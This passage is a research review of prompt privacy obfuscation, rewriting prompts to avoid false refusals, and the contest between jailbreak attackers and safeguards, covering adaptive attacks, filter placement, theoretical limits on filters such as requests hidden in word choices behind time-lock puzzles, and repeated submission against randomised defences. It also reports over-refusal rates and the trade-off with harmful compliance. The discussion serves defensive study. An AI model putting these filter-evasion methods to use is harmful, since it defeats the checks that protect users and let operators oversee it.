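At ε = 7 the model restored most private words, so that setting offers little privacy. The difference between the two kinds of words is largest at 5.5, which Batan Arachchige and colleagues recommend for GPT-4o mini; they recommend 6.0 for Llama. The model restored private words at about the rate expected for random strings of the same length, which suggests that it mostly recovered those that the noise had barely changed. It also suggests that the model didn't combine repeated copies of a name, so a determined observer might recover more.

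The medical records contain 22 private items on average, and even at 5.5, about four of them would be restored if each were a single word. Full names were harder to restore than single names, and streets were harder than cities or hospitals. The method also leaves a diagnosis readable if it consists of common words, because it protects rare spellings rather than sensitive meanings.

To measure usefulness, Batan Arachchige and colleagues had the model summarise the noisy text and compared the result with a summary of the original. At ε = 5.5 the similarity was about 80%. This score reflects overall meaning, so a wrong number may barely lower it. A two-digit dose in a medical record stays intact only 53% of the time at this setting. In about 4% of cases it becomes a different two-digit number, with nothing to mark it as wrong. In the remaining cases it contains at least one non-digit character,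 and the model has to guess the dose.

Asking GPT-4o mini to restore the text a second time made little difference. At ε = 5.5, the share of private words restored rose by 1.5 points, compared with 0.7 points for ordinary words. Batan Arachchige and colleagues point out that almost 99% of the newly restored words were ordinary, but the records contain far more ordinary words than private ones.

They also compared the method with Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for detecting and removing personal details. Presidio kept the summaries close to the originals because it leaves most of the text unchanged. But it can miss details in unusual formats, such as a hospital's internal record number. Random noise affects every word, whether or not a program recognises it as private.

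### Replacing the word

Disguising a name leaves some of its letters in the prompt, whereas replacing it leaves none. Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-adversarial Learning*, use replacement in a tool called PromptObfus, which runs on the user's own computer:

1. A program finds names of people, places and organisations and blanks them out. It also blanks out a random share of the other words, in case they give something away.
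2. A small language model suggests words that would fit each blank.
3. The tool discards suggestions too close in meaning to the original word.
4. A second local model tests how much each remaining suggestion would disturb the task, and the tool picks the one that disturbs it least.

For the last step, the tool calculates

Δ(w) = ‖∂L / ∂x′‖,

where x′ is the prompt with the word w filled in and L is the local model's error on the task. A small value means that the error hardly reacts to small changes in the prompt, which PromptObfus takes as a sign that w is a safe substitute.

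In one example, "a 39-year-old driver in Toronto" describes his moods to a psychologist. He becomes "a commercial driver of two" when a tenth of the other words are blanked out, and "a commercial assistant in LA" when a fifth are. His moods remain recognisable, so the model can still suggest a diagnosis. If he had asked for a psychologist near his home, the replacement would have made the answer useless.

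The table shows results for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The attack was an attempt to extract named people, places and organisations from the altered text.

| Method | Names extracted | Correct classifications |
|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 87.2% |
| Presidio | 0% | 84.8% |
| PromptObfus, a tenth of other words blanked out | 0% | 84.8% |
| PromptObfus, three tenths | 0% | 81.6% |
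| Paraphrasing (DP-Prompt) | 72.5% | 86.3% |
| Random similar words (SanText) | 92.5% | 49.3% |

Presidio did as well as PromptObfus on both measures, but PromptObfus did better in a separate test that hid words in the altered text one by one and had a program guess the original. The program succeeded 45% of the time against Presidio, 41% against PromptObfus with a tenth of other words blanked out, and 30% with three tenths blanked out. The zeros are also less impressive than they look, since the attack sought only the kinds of names these tools are designed to remove.

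No experiment has compared PromptObfus directly with random characters. Random characters require no extra model, but the original word may still be recoverable. PromptObfus requires two local models, one of them preferably trained for the task, and it fails when its first step misses a private detail. It also puts false information into the prompt, which can end up in the answer. A neutral placeholder such as "[CITY]" avoids this, and the user's computer can swap the real word back in afterwards.

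### Clues in the rest of the text

Removing a name from a prompt may not protect the user's privacy, because a model can infer personal facts from harmless remarks. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) asked 240 people in the United States to rewrite short comments so that a model could no longer infer a particular fact about the writer. Only 28% of their rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's, but a user who asks ChatGPT to do this has already sent the original to the provider.

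One comment came from a taxi driver who found that people respected him more for driving them around after he turned 30. A participant reworded the driving as giving people rides, but the model still inferred his job. When ChatGPT removed all mention of driving, the model failed to infer it. Someone else hid a writer's business degree by changing "MBA" to "my degree".

Wang and colleagues sorted 124 of the rewrites by strategy, and some used more than one:

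| Strategy | Share of rewrites using it | Share of those that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 60% | 37% |
| Leaving something out | 33% | 63% |
| Using a more general word | 19% | 67% |
| Making the text ambiguous | 11% | 71% |
| Adding misleading information | 10% | 58% |

The success rates overstate how often rewrites work in general, because the researchers tried to choose equal numbers of successes and failures. The last two rows also cover only about a dozen rewrites each. But the low rate for paraphrasing makes sense, since a paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning, which includes the clue. Separators change even less than a paraphrase, so they should be even weaker against this kind of inference.

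Context can also help a model undo random word replacement. In *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025) used SanText to replace words in restaurant and shop reviews. They then gave models three pairs of original and altered reviews and asked them to restore the rest. At the strictest setting, GPT-4o mini raised the reviews' average similarity in meaning to the originals from 0.42 to 0.62, where 1 is identical.

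Restoring an altered review can reveal what it said while making its author harder to identify, but the effect depends on the model. A classifier trained on ordinary reviews by ten people identified the author of 43% of the altered reviews. The figure fell to 33% for reviews restored by GPT-4o mini, perhaps because the model rewrote them in its own style, and rose to 58% for those restored by Gemini 2.0 Flash.

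### Rewriting to avoid a refusal

A user who rewrites a prompt to avoid a false refusal wants the model to understand the whole prompt. The user tries to remove the word that triggers the refusal, for example by replacing "kill" with "terminate" in a question about a computer process.

In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of doing this on 340 safe prompts that contain alarming words and 240 unsafe prompts. They found the trigger words with SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributes to a model's output. Its accuracy was 82%, measured against the words that people had marked as triggers. They then told the model to ignore the word, had another model rephrase the prompt, or used what they call attention steering, which reduces the word's influence inside the model. The table shows how often each Llama model complied.

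| Model | Prompts | No change | Ignore the word | Rephrasing | Attention steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Safe | 94.0% | 95.4% | 97.9% | 96.8% |
| Llama-2-13B | Safe | 86.8% | 92.1% | 97.5% | 96.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Safe | 88.4% | 91.5% | 96.8% | 93.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Safe | 91.6% | 93.0% | 98.7% | 96.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | Unsafe | 39.0% | 40.5% | 43.2% | 50.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | Unsafe | 28.5% | 30.5% | 32.0% | 44.0% |
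| Llama-3-8B | Unsafe | 65.0% | 68.5% | 68.0% | 78.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Unsafe | 68.5% | 71.0% | 70.0% | 71.5% |

All three methods raised compliance with both safe and unsafe prompts in every model. Rephrasing was the most selective, removing 65% to 85% of the refusals of safe prompts but only 5% to 9% of the refusals of unsafe ones. Attention steering removed 10% to 39% of the refusals of unsafe prompts. For rephrasing, the increase in compliance with unsafe prompts was four to ten prompts per model, so the individual figures are uncertain.

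Yuan and colleagues describe all three methods as requiring no access to the model's parameters. But attention steering requires control over the model's internal computation, so users of a commercial chat service can't apply it, though they can rephrase a prompt or add an instruction.

The safe prompts in this test look harmful by design, so ordinary users would gain less. Some larger models also rarely refuse these prompts. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused 3.9% of them, and Llama-3.3-70B refused 5.4%.

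### Changing the prompt or correcting the model

Rewriting a prompt works immediately, even on models that the user can't retrain, and it doesn't change the model for anyone else. An application's developer may also have context that the model lacks. The developer of a programming tool, for example, can safely assume that "kill" refers to a process.

A refusal alone doesn't show whether the model made a mistake, so a program that rewrites every refused prompt also gives harmful requests a second chance. A safer design would have a guard model check the original prompts, and the program would rewrite only those classified as harmless. The guard may still make the same mistake as the model.

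Replacing "kill" with "terminate" makes the harmless meaning clearer to the model and to any filter. Putting a separator inside "kill" might also avoid a refusal, but only by making the word harder for the safeguards to recognise.

Correcting the model addresses the cause of false refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that refusal training teaches a model to associate refusal with everything in a harmful request, including its harmless parts. A model trained to refuse help with a fake testimonial video may also learn to refuse requests that mention making a video. To test this, the researchers removed the harmful intent from training requests and kept the rest. A Llama-3 model without refusal training refused 3.6% of these cleaned requests. After training on only harmful requests and refusals, it refused all of them.

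Developers usually add harmless requests with helpful answers to limit this effect. The training then minimises

L = α × L(harmful requests, refusals) + (1 − α) × L(harmless requests, answers),

where α sets the weight of the refusals. With α = 0.2 and general harmless examples, the model still refused 71% of the cleaned requests. It also refused 45% of loose rewordings that left out some of the original details, so even a user who rephrases freely may not escape an overly broad refusal.

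Xue and colleagues therefore used the cleaned requests as the harmless examples. They tried supervised training and reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. The table shows their results for Llama-3, averaged over five sets of harmless prompts and three sets of harmful ones.

| Training | Harmless examples | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.5% | 83.4% |
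| Supervised | About 22,000 general | 89.6% | 0.5% |
| Supervised | 248 matched | 28.5% | 4.4% |
| Reinforcement | General | 34.9% | 2.8% |
| Reinforcement | Matched | 16.2% | 13.3% |

The matched examples greatly reduced false refusals, but in both kinds of training the model also answered more harmful requests. Neither training the model nor rewriting prompts avoids that trade-off entirely, although only the provider can do the training and measure its effect on all users. The paper counts refusals by looking for their usual phrases, so its rates are approximate. After supervised training with matched examples, the model still refused more than a quarter of the harmless prompts, so users still have a reason to rewrite theirs.

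## How attackers and defenders adapt to each other

Attackers reword refused prompts and try again, as ordinary users do, but often with more patience and sometimes with knowledge of how the safeguard works. A defence that stops today's attacks may therefore do little against attacks that people write after studying it.

### What the attacker knows

Reš and colleagues distinguish attackers by how much they know about the defence. Suppose a shop's chatbot adds a semicolon before every fifth word of each prompt. A defence-unaware attacker writes prompts for the undefended model and doesn't know that the chatbot alters them. A defence-aware attacker knows that the shop rewrites prompts, but not how. A rule-aware attacker knows where the semicolons go and can design prompts to account for them.

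Most tests of rewriting defences, including the AlcaTRAz test, cover only attackers who don't know about the defence. In 2023, Jain and colleagues gave some attackers full knowledge of it. To get past a fluency test, their search program had to find strings that were both effective and fluent, which it usually couldn't do. They concluded that adaptive attacks are harder to carry out on text than on images, and proposed judging a defence partly by how much computing it forces an attacker to use. The attack they studied already took 513,000 model evaluations. They also warned that better search programs might soon make these attacks easier.

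Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, reject any artificial limit on the attacker's budget. They consider a defence insecure if it fails after a day's work on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors. Whether that standard is appropriate depends on how much harm one successful attack can do. Making attacks expensive is very useful to a shop that wants its chatbot to avoid an awkward subject. It is less useful to a service where one harmful answer could do lasting damage, because an attacker can search for a working prompt once and then share it.

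In evaluations from 2025 and 2026, most defences that had stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks failed once attackers adjusted their prompts to the defence. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences using search programs and a competition with more than 500 people. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports the same pattern for prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page divert a model from the user's task.

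The twelve defences included RPO, the learned defensive text mentioned earlier, but none of them splits words or adds punctuation. The closest evidence on defences that rewrite prompts is earlier work that Reš and colleagues cite, in which adaptive attacks usually succeeded against SmoothLLM. Reš and colleagues leave testing their own rule against adaptive attacks to future work.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes an adaptive test for programs that monitor the actions of AI agents. The attacker knows the exact policy, and the testers record attack success, lost usefulness and added delay. A prompt rewriter could be tested the same way. Passing would be good evidence that the defence works, but not proof, because the testers can only try the attacks they think of.

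### Where the rewriter goes

The order of the components matters even against an attacker who knows nothing. Suppose, with invented figures, that an input filter catches 90% of harmful prompts and that the model refuses 90% of those it receives. Suppose also that splitting words lowers these rates to 50% and 60%. If the two checks fail independently, the results are:

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Filter misses | Model answers | Get through |
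|---|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Splitting before both checks | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Splitting after the filter | 10% | 40% | 4% |

Splitting weakens the model's refusals equally in the last two rows. The fivefold difference comes from the filter, which receives normal text only if the operator splits the words after filtering.

Real checks probably don't fail independently, since a request that is hard for the filter to recognise may be hard for the model too. In the worst case, where their failures overlap as much as possible, 10% of harmful prompts get through without splitting, 40% with splitting before both checks, and 10% with splitting after the filter. Splitting after the filter is therefore still better than splitting before both checks.

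The operator has this choice only with its own rewriter. If the sender has already split the words, both checks receive them split, unless the filter works on a cleaned copy.

The table also gives splitting no credit for breaking attack strings. Suppose that the model refuses only 10% of requests with such a string, and that splitting raises this to 60%, the same as for other split requests. With splitting after the filter, the share of these requests that gets through falls from 9% to 4%, while the share of plain harmful requests rises from 1% to 4%. If *a* is the share of harmful prompts that contain a string, the two effects cancel when

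1 + 8a = 4,

which gives a = 37.5%. The filter's quality changes this a great deal. If a fluency test raises the share of attack strings caught to 99%, splitting pays off only when more than 86% of harmful prompts contain one. An operator with a good fluency test has much less to gain from a rewriter.

The order of checks also affects how much computing they use. In *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline*, Rao, Singh and colleagues (2025) normalise the text and run a lightweight word-based classifier early on, followed by more computationally demanding checks and a scan of the answer. This saves computing on prompts that an early stage rejects, but harmless prompts, which make up most traffic on an ordinary service, still have to pass every stage. The Anthropic system described earlier avoids this by using a lightweight check to select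 which exchanges need the more demanding one.

### Whether better models widen the gap

Suppose the shop keeps the same word list for five years but replaces its model every year, and each new model understands more kinds of altered text. Prompts that passed the filter but confused earlier models now get an answer. In the example used earlier, where a filter misses 30% of altered prompts, increasing the share the model understands from 45% to 90% raises the smallest possible gap from zero to 20%.

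There is good evidence that more capable models understand obfuscated text better. Larger models in a family handled single-character tokens better than small ones. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that, under complex jailbreaks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, while the stronger Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7%. They tested 28 jailbreaks of many kinds, so these figures don't isolate the effect of splitting words.

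One reply is that a model that understands the request better can also recognise that it is harmful. The evidence for this is mixed. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) found that more capable models were harder to jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about tests with leading AI companies, Davies reports only a weak link, in which capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, larger models tended to resist better, but the sample was seven models, so the trend could be due to chance. A three-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful answers less often (30.8%) than a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model (62.0%).

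The kind of attack may explain some of the disagreement. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* found that more capable small models were better at refusing openly harmful requests, but larger ones were more vulnerable to one of the subtler attacks. A broken-up request is openly harmful once the model has pieced it together, so capability should help more against it than against a request disguised by a clever story. Qwen-3-4B refused more altered requests when it reasoned first, which fits that expectation.

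The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes two years of tests by the country's AI Security Institute. According to Computer Weekly, the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests, rose from minutes to several hours over several model generations, though every system remained open to some bypass. Davies attributes the improvement in safeguards to investment rather than to the models' intelligence. A capable model can recognise a disguised request, but its developers still have to train it to refuse.

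Better models also help attackers. The red-teaming study found that a model's skill at writing jailbreaks correlates strongly with its general capability (above 0.84), so an unchanged model becomes easier to attack as new ones appear.

Filters can improve as well. *PromptArmor* (2025) uses a language model to filter out prompt injections, and its error rates stayed low against attacks that a search program had tuned against it. The developers ran that test themselves and used only one search method. The shop could likewise replace its word list with a language model, but the filter would then cost much more to run. It would also be neither small nor fixed, so the original argument, which concerned a small, fixed filter, would not apply to it. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one useful layer of defence, because filters stop unsophisticated attempts.

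The last reply is that an output filter can check the answer whatever the prompt looked like. If the filter catches 80% of the harmful answers in the invented example, independently of the other checks, the 20% that get through fall to 4%, and the 4% to 0.8%. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this reply. It tested nine defence set-ups against an adaptive attacker, and the only one that held was a program that checked each answer before the user received it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. But the attacker was trying to extract secrets that the operator had planted, so the operator knew exactly what to look for. Harmful answers can be worded in many ways, and the subject of some is clear only when they are read together with the prompt. An output check is the strongest of the three replies for ordinary altered prompts, which usually get answers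 in normal spelling, but it is weaker when the user can influence the form of the answer.

### What theory rules out

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) ask in *LLM Censorship* whether any filter could be reliable in principle. They start from Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. A prompt can contain a program, so no filter can always determine what following the prompt would lead to. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real prompts and computers, which are finite, because it assumes unlimited memory and inputs of any length. Virus scanners nonetheless show how hard the problem is in practice.

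Their result about output filters does cover texts of limited length. It assumes the model can apply any reversible code a user describes, and that a coded version of a forbidden text counts as forbidden if the user can decode it. Suppose the shop forbids the sentence "The lantern is faulty" and allows "The kettle is blue". The user and the model might be using a code in which the second sentence stands for the first. A filter without access to the code can't rule this out, so it has to block both. The same reasoning applies to every other sentence, so the filter must block either everything or nothing.

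This standard is demanding because the mere possibility of a code is enough reason to block. The code also has to reach the model, usually through the prompt, where another check may detect it. Glukhov and colleagues don't prove that input filtering is impossible. They also say that their strict result about output filters wouldn't apply to a checker that reads the prompt and the answer together, and they don't cover checks on the model's hidden states. They consider some measures still possible, including limiting which data and tools an untrusted user's prompt can reach, monitoring users, and restricting prompts to approved templates.

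*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on filters that are weaker than the model. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a source of harmful prompts, and a model that acts on them, such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computing to solve.

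The puzzle they use asks for

r^(2^t) mod n,

the remainder after squaring r a total of t times and dividing by n, where n is the product of two secret primes. With r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77, someone who doesn't know the primes squares ten times, keeping only the remainder at each step, and gets 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can replace the exponent 2^10 = 1,024 with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The remainder is 4, and 2^4 = 16. In a real puzzle the primes are far too large to find by trial, and t is large enough that the model has time for the squaring but the filter doesn't.

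In the proof, the sender hides a request behind such a puzzle and encodes it in choices between equally natural words. The filter receives a normal-looking prompt, but the model recovers the choices, solves the puzzle and carries out the request.

Ball and colleagues concede that this model is contrived, since ordinary models don't solve puzzles hidden in word choices. The theorem shows that such a model can exist, so no low-compute filter is guaranteed to work for every model. It doesn't show that low-compute filters fail for the models people use. A hyphen in "lantern" also isn't a time-lock puzzle, because a simple program can remove it. Ball and colleagues answer that flaws in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them, and cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. This is a good reason to distrust guarantees, but it gives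 no estimate of how often a filter will fail.

If the model shares a secret key with the sender, or publishes a key that the sender can use, the result extends to filters with far more computing power, under standard assumptions about encryption. Another theorem covers filters that rewrite the prompt, as splitting and punctuation defences do. It relies on watermarks, which are hidden statistical marks in a text. If a watermark can survive every edit the rewriter is allowed to make, so can a hidden request. A rewriter that must preserve the meaning of harmless prompts can make only limited edits, so it is not guaranteed to destroy every hidden message. The proof requires a watermark that withstands those edits, and Ball and colleagues say that fully provable watermarking has not yet been achieved.

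The theorem based on slower filters doesn't rule out an input filter as powerful as the model, but Ball and colleagues ask who would then check that filter. The versions with keys do rule out such a filter, as long as it lacks the secret key. For output filters, Ball and colleagues construct harmful answers that a filter can't distinguish from safe ones, even if it runs for longer than the model. None of these results covers safeguards inside the model, such as better refusal training or a probe on its hidden states.

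### Fixed, random and secret rules

An operator who rewrites prompts can use a fixed rule, which changes a given prompt the same way every time, or draw new edits for each submission. An attacker can't predict random edits, but can resubmit the same prompt until the edits fail to stop it. If a random defence stops a given prompt with probability p, it stops all N submissions of that prompt with probability p^N. A SmoothLLM vote that stops an attack 92% of the time would stop all ten of ten submissions less than half the time.

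In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call randomised defences' vulnerability to repeated attempts the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. They tested it on image classifiers that take a vote over many noisy copies of a picture, and found that the protection came from the vote rather than the randomness. Using the same noise every time made the defence more robust against repeated attempts. With at least five copies, it was also about as robust as random noise against an attacker who knew the system.

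The advantage of a fixed rule is probably smaller for language models. Their answers usually involve some randomness, so resubmitting a prompt can produce a different answer even if the defence rewrites it the same way each time. An attacker can also change a word between attempts. A prompt that gets past a fixed rule once is also likely to get past it again.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that a defence with a vast number of random settings may be little harder to defeat than one with a few. The 138 billion tokenizations of a ten-word sentence in the earlier example therefore don't show how secure random tokenization is.

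A fixed rule protects better while it stays secret. Jain and colleagues point out that Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID owe much of their security to secret parameters, and they think a realistic attacker would lack access to such details. Nasr and colleagues follow the older computer security principle that a defence should hold even when the attacker knows its design. The defences they tested that relied on hidden information also failed. An attacker can often learn enough from a system's answers to defeat the rule without obtaining it.

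| Rule | Same prompt sent again | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and public | Same edits | Attackers can prepare for it in advance |
| Fixed and secret | Same edits | Secrecy may end through a leak or repeated testing |
| Random | New edits | Each attempt is another chance |

Giving each operator a separate secret rule would at least stop one successful attack from working against all of them. AlcaTRAz would need a new search of about 1.2 million answers for each operator, and another whenever an operator wanted to replace its rule.

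### Delay, tokens and refused users

The defences differ greatly in how many tokens they use. The table applies the growth rates given earlier to a hypothetical exchange with a 100-token prompt and a 400-token answer. It assumes that paraphrases are as long as the original and ignores the tokens that typing errors add.

| Defence | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 400 |
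| BPE-dropout at p = 0.1 | 125 | 400 |
| AlcaTRAz, full allowance | 160 | 400 |
| Paraphrasing | 200 | 500 |
| SmoothLLM, ten copies | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Semantic smoothing, ten copies | 2,000 | 5,000 |

The delay a defence adds depends partly on whether its steps can run in parallel. An operator with enough hardware can process SmoothLLM's copies at the same time, so the user may wait little longer than for one answer. A paraphrase has to be finished before the model can start. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, paraphrasing was the slowest defence, at 7.0 seconds. It also failed to help Mistral-7B, which gave harmful answers to 12 of 20 prompts with paraphrasing and 10 without. A standing reminder to behave safely adds only a few tokens and cut the number from 10 to 2. However, the prompts were fixed, and 20 are too few to rank the defences.

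Rao and colleagues report that the average time was 47 seconds with their lightweight classifier and about 450 seconds with the guard model ShieldGemma. They measured this only on attack prompts, and ShieldGemma let about 95% of them through, so some of the extra time may have come from the protected model answering them.

The classifier missed only 3.5% of attacks, but it blocked 13% of harmless prompts, while ShieldGemma blocked only about 2% of them. The paper counts "harmless" as the positive class, so the 87% sensitivity it reports for the classifier is the share of harmless prompts that passed. On a service where one prompt in a thousand is an attack, the classifier would block about 135 harmless prompts for every attack it stopped.

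False refusals also accumulate when a system layers several checks. Five checks that each wrongly block 2% of harmless prompts would together block 9.6% if their errors were independent. Many users whose harmless prompts are blocked will reword them and try again, which makes these users harder to distinguish from attackers if the operator watches for repeated attempts.
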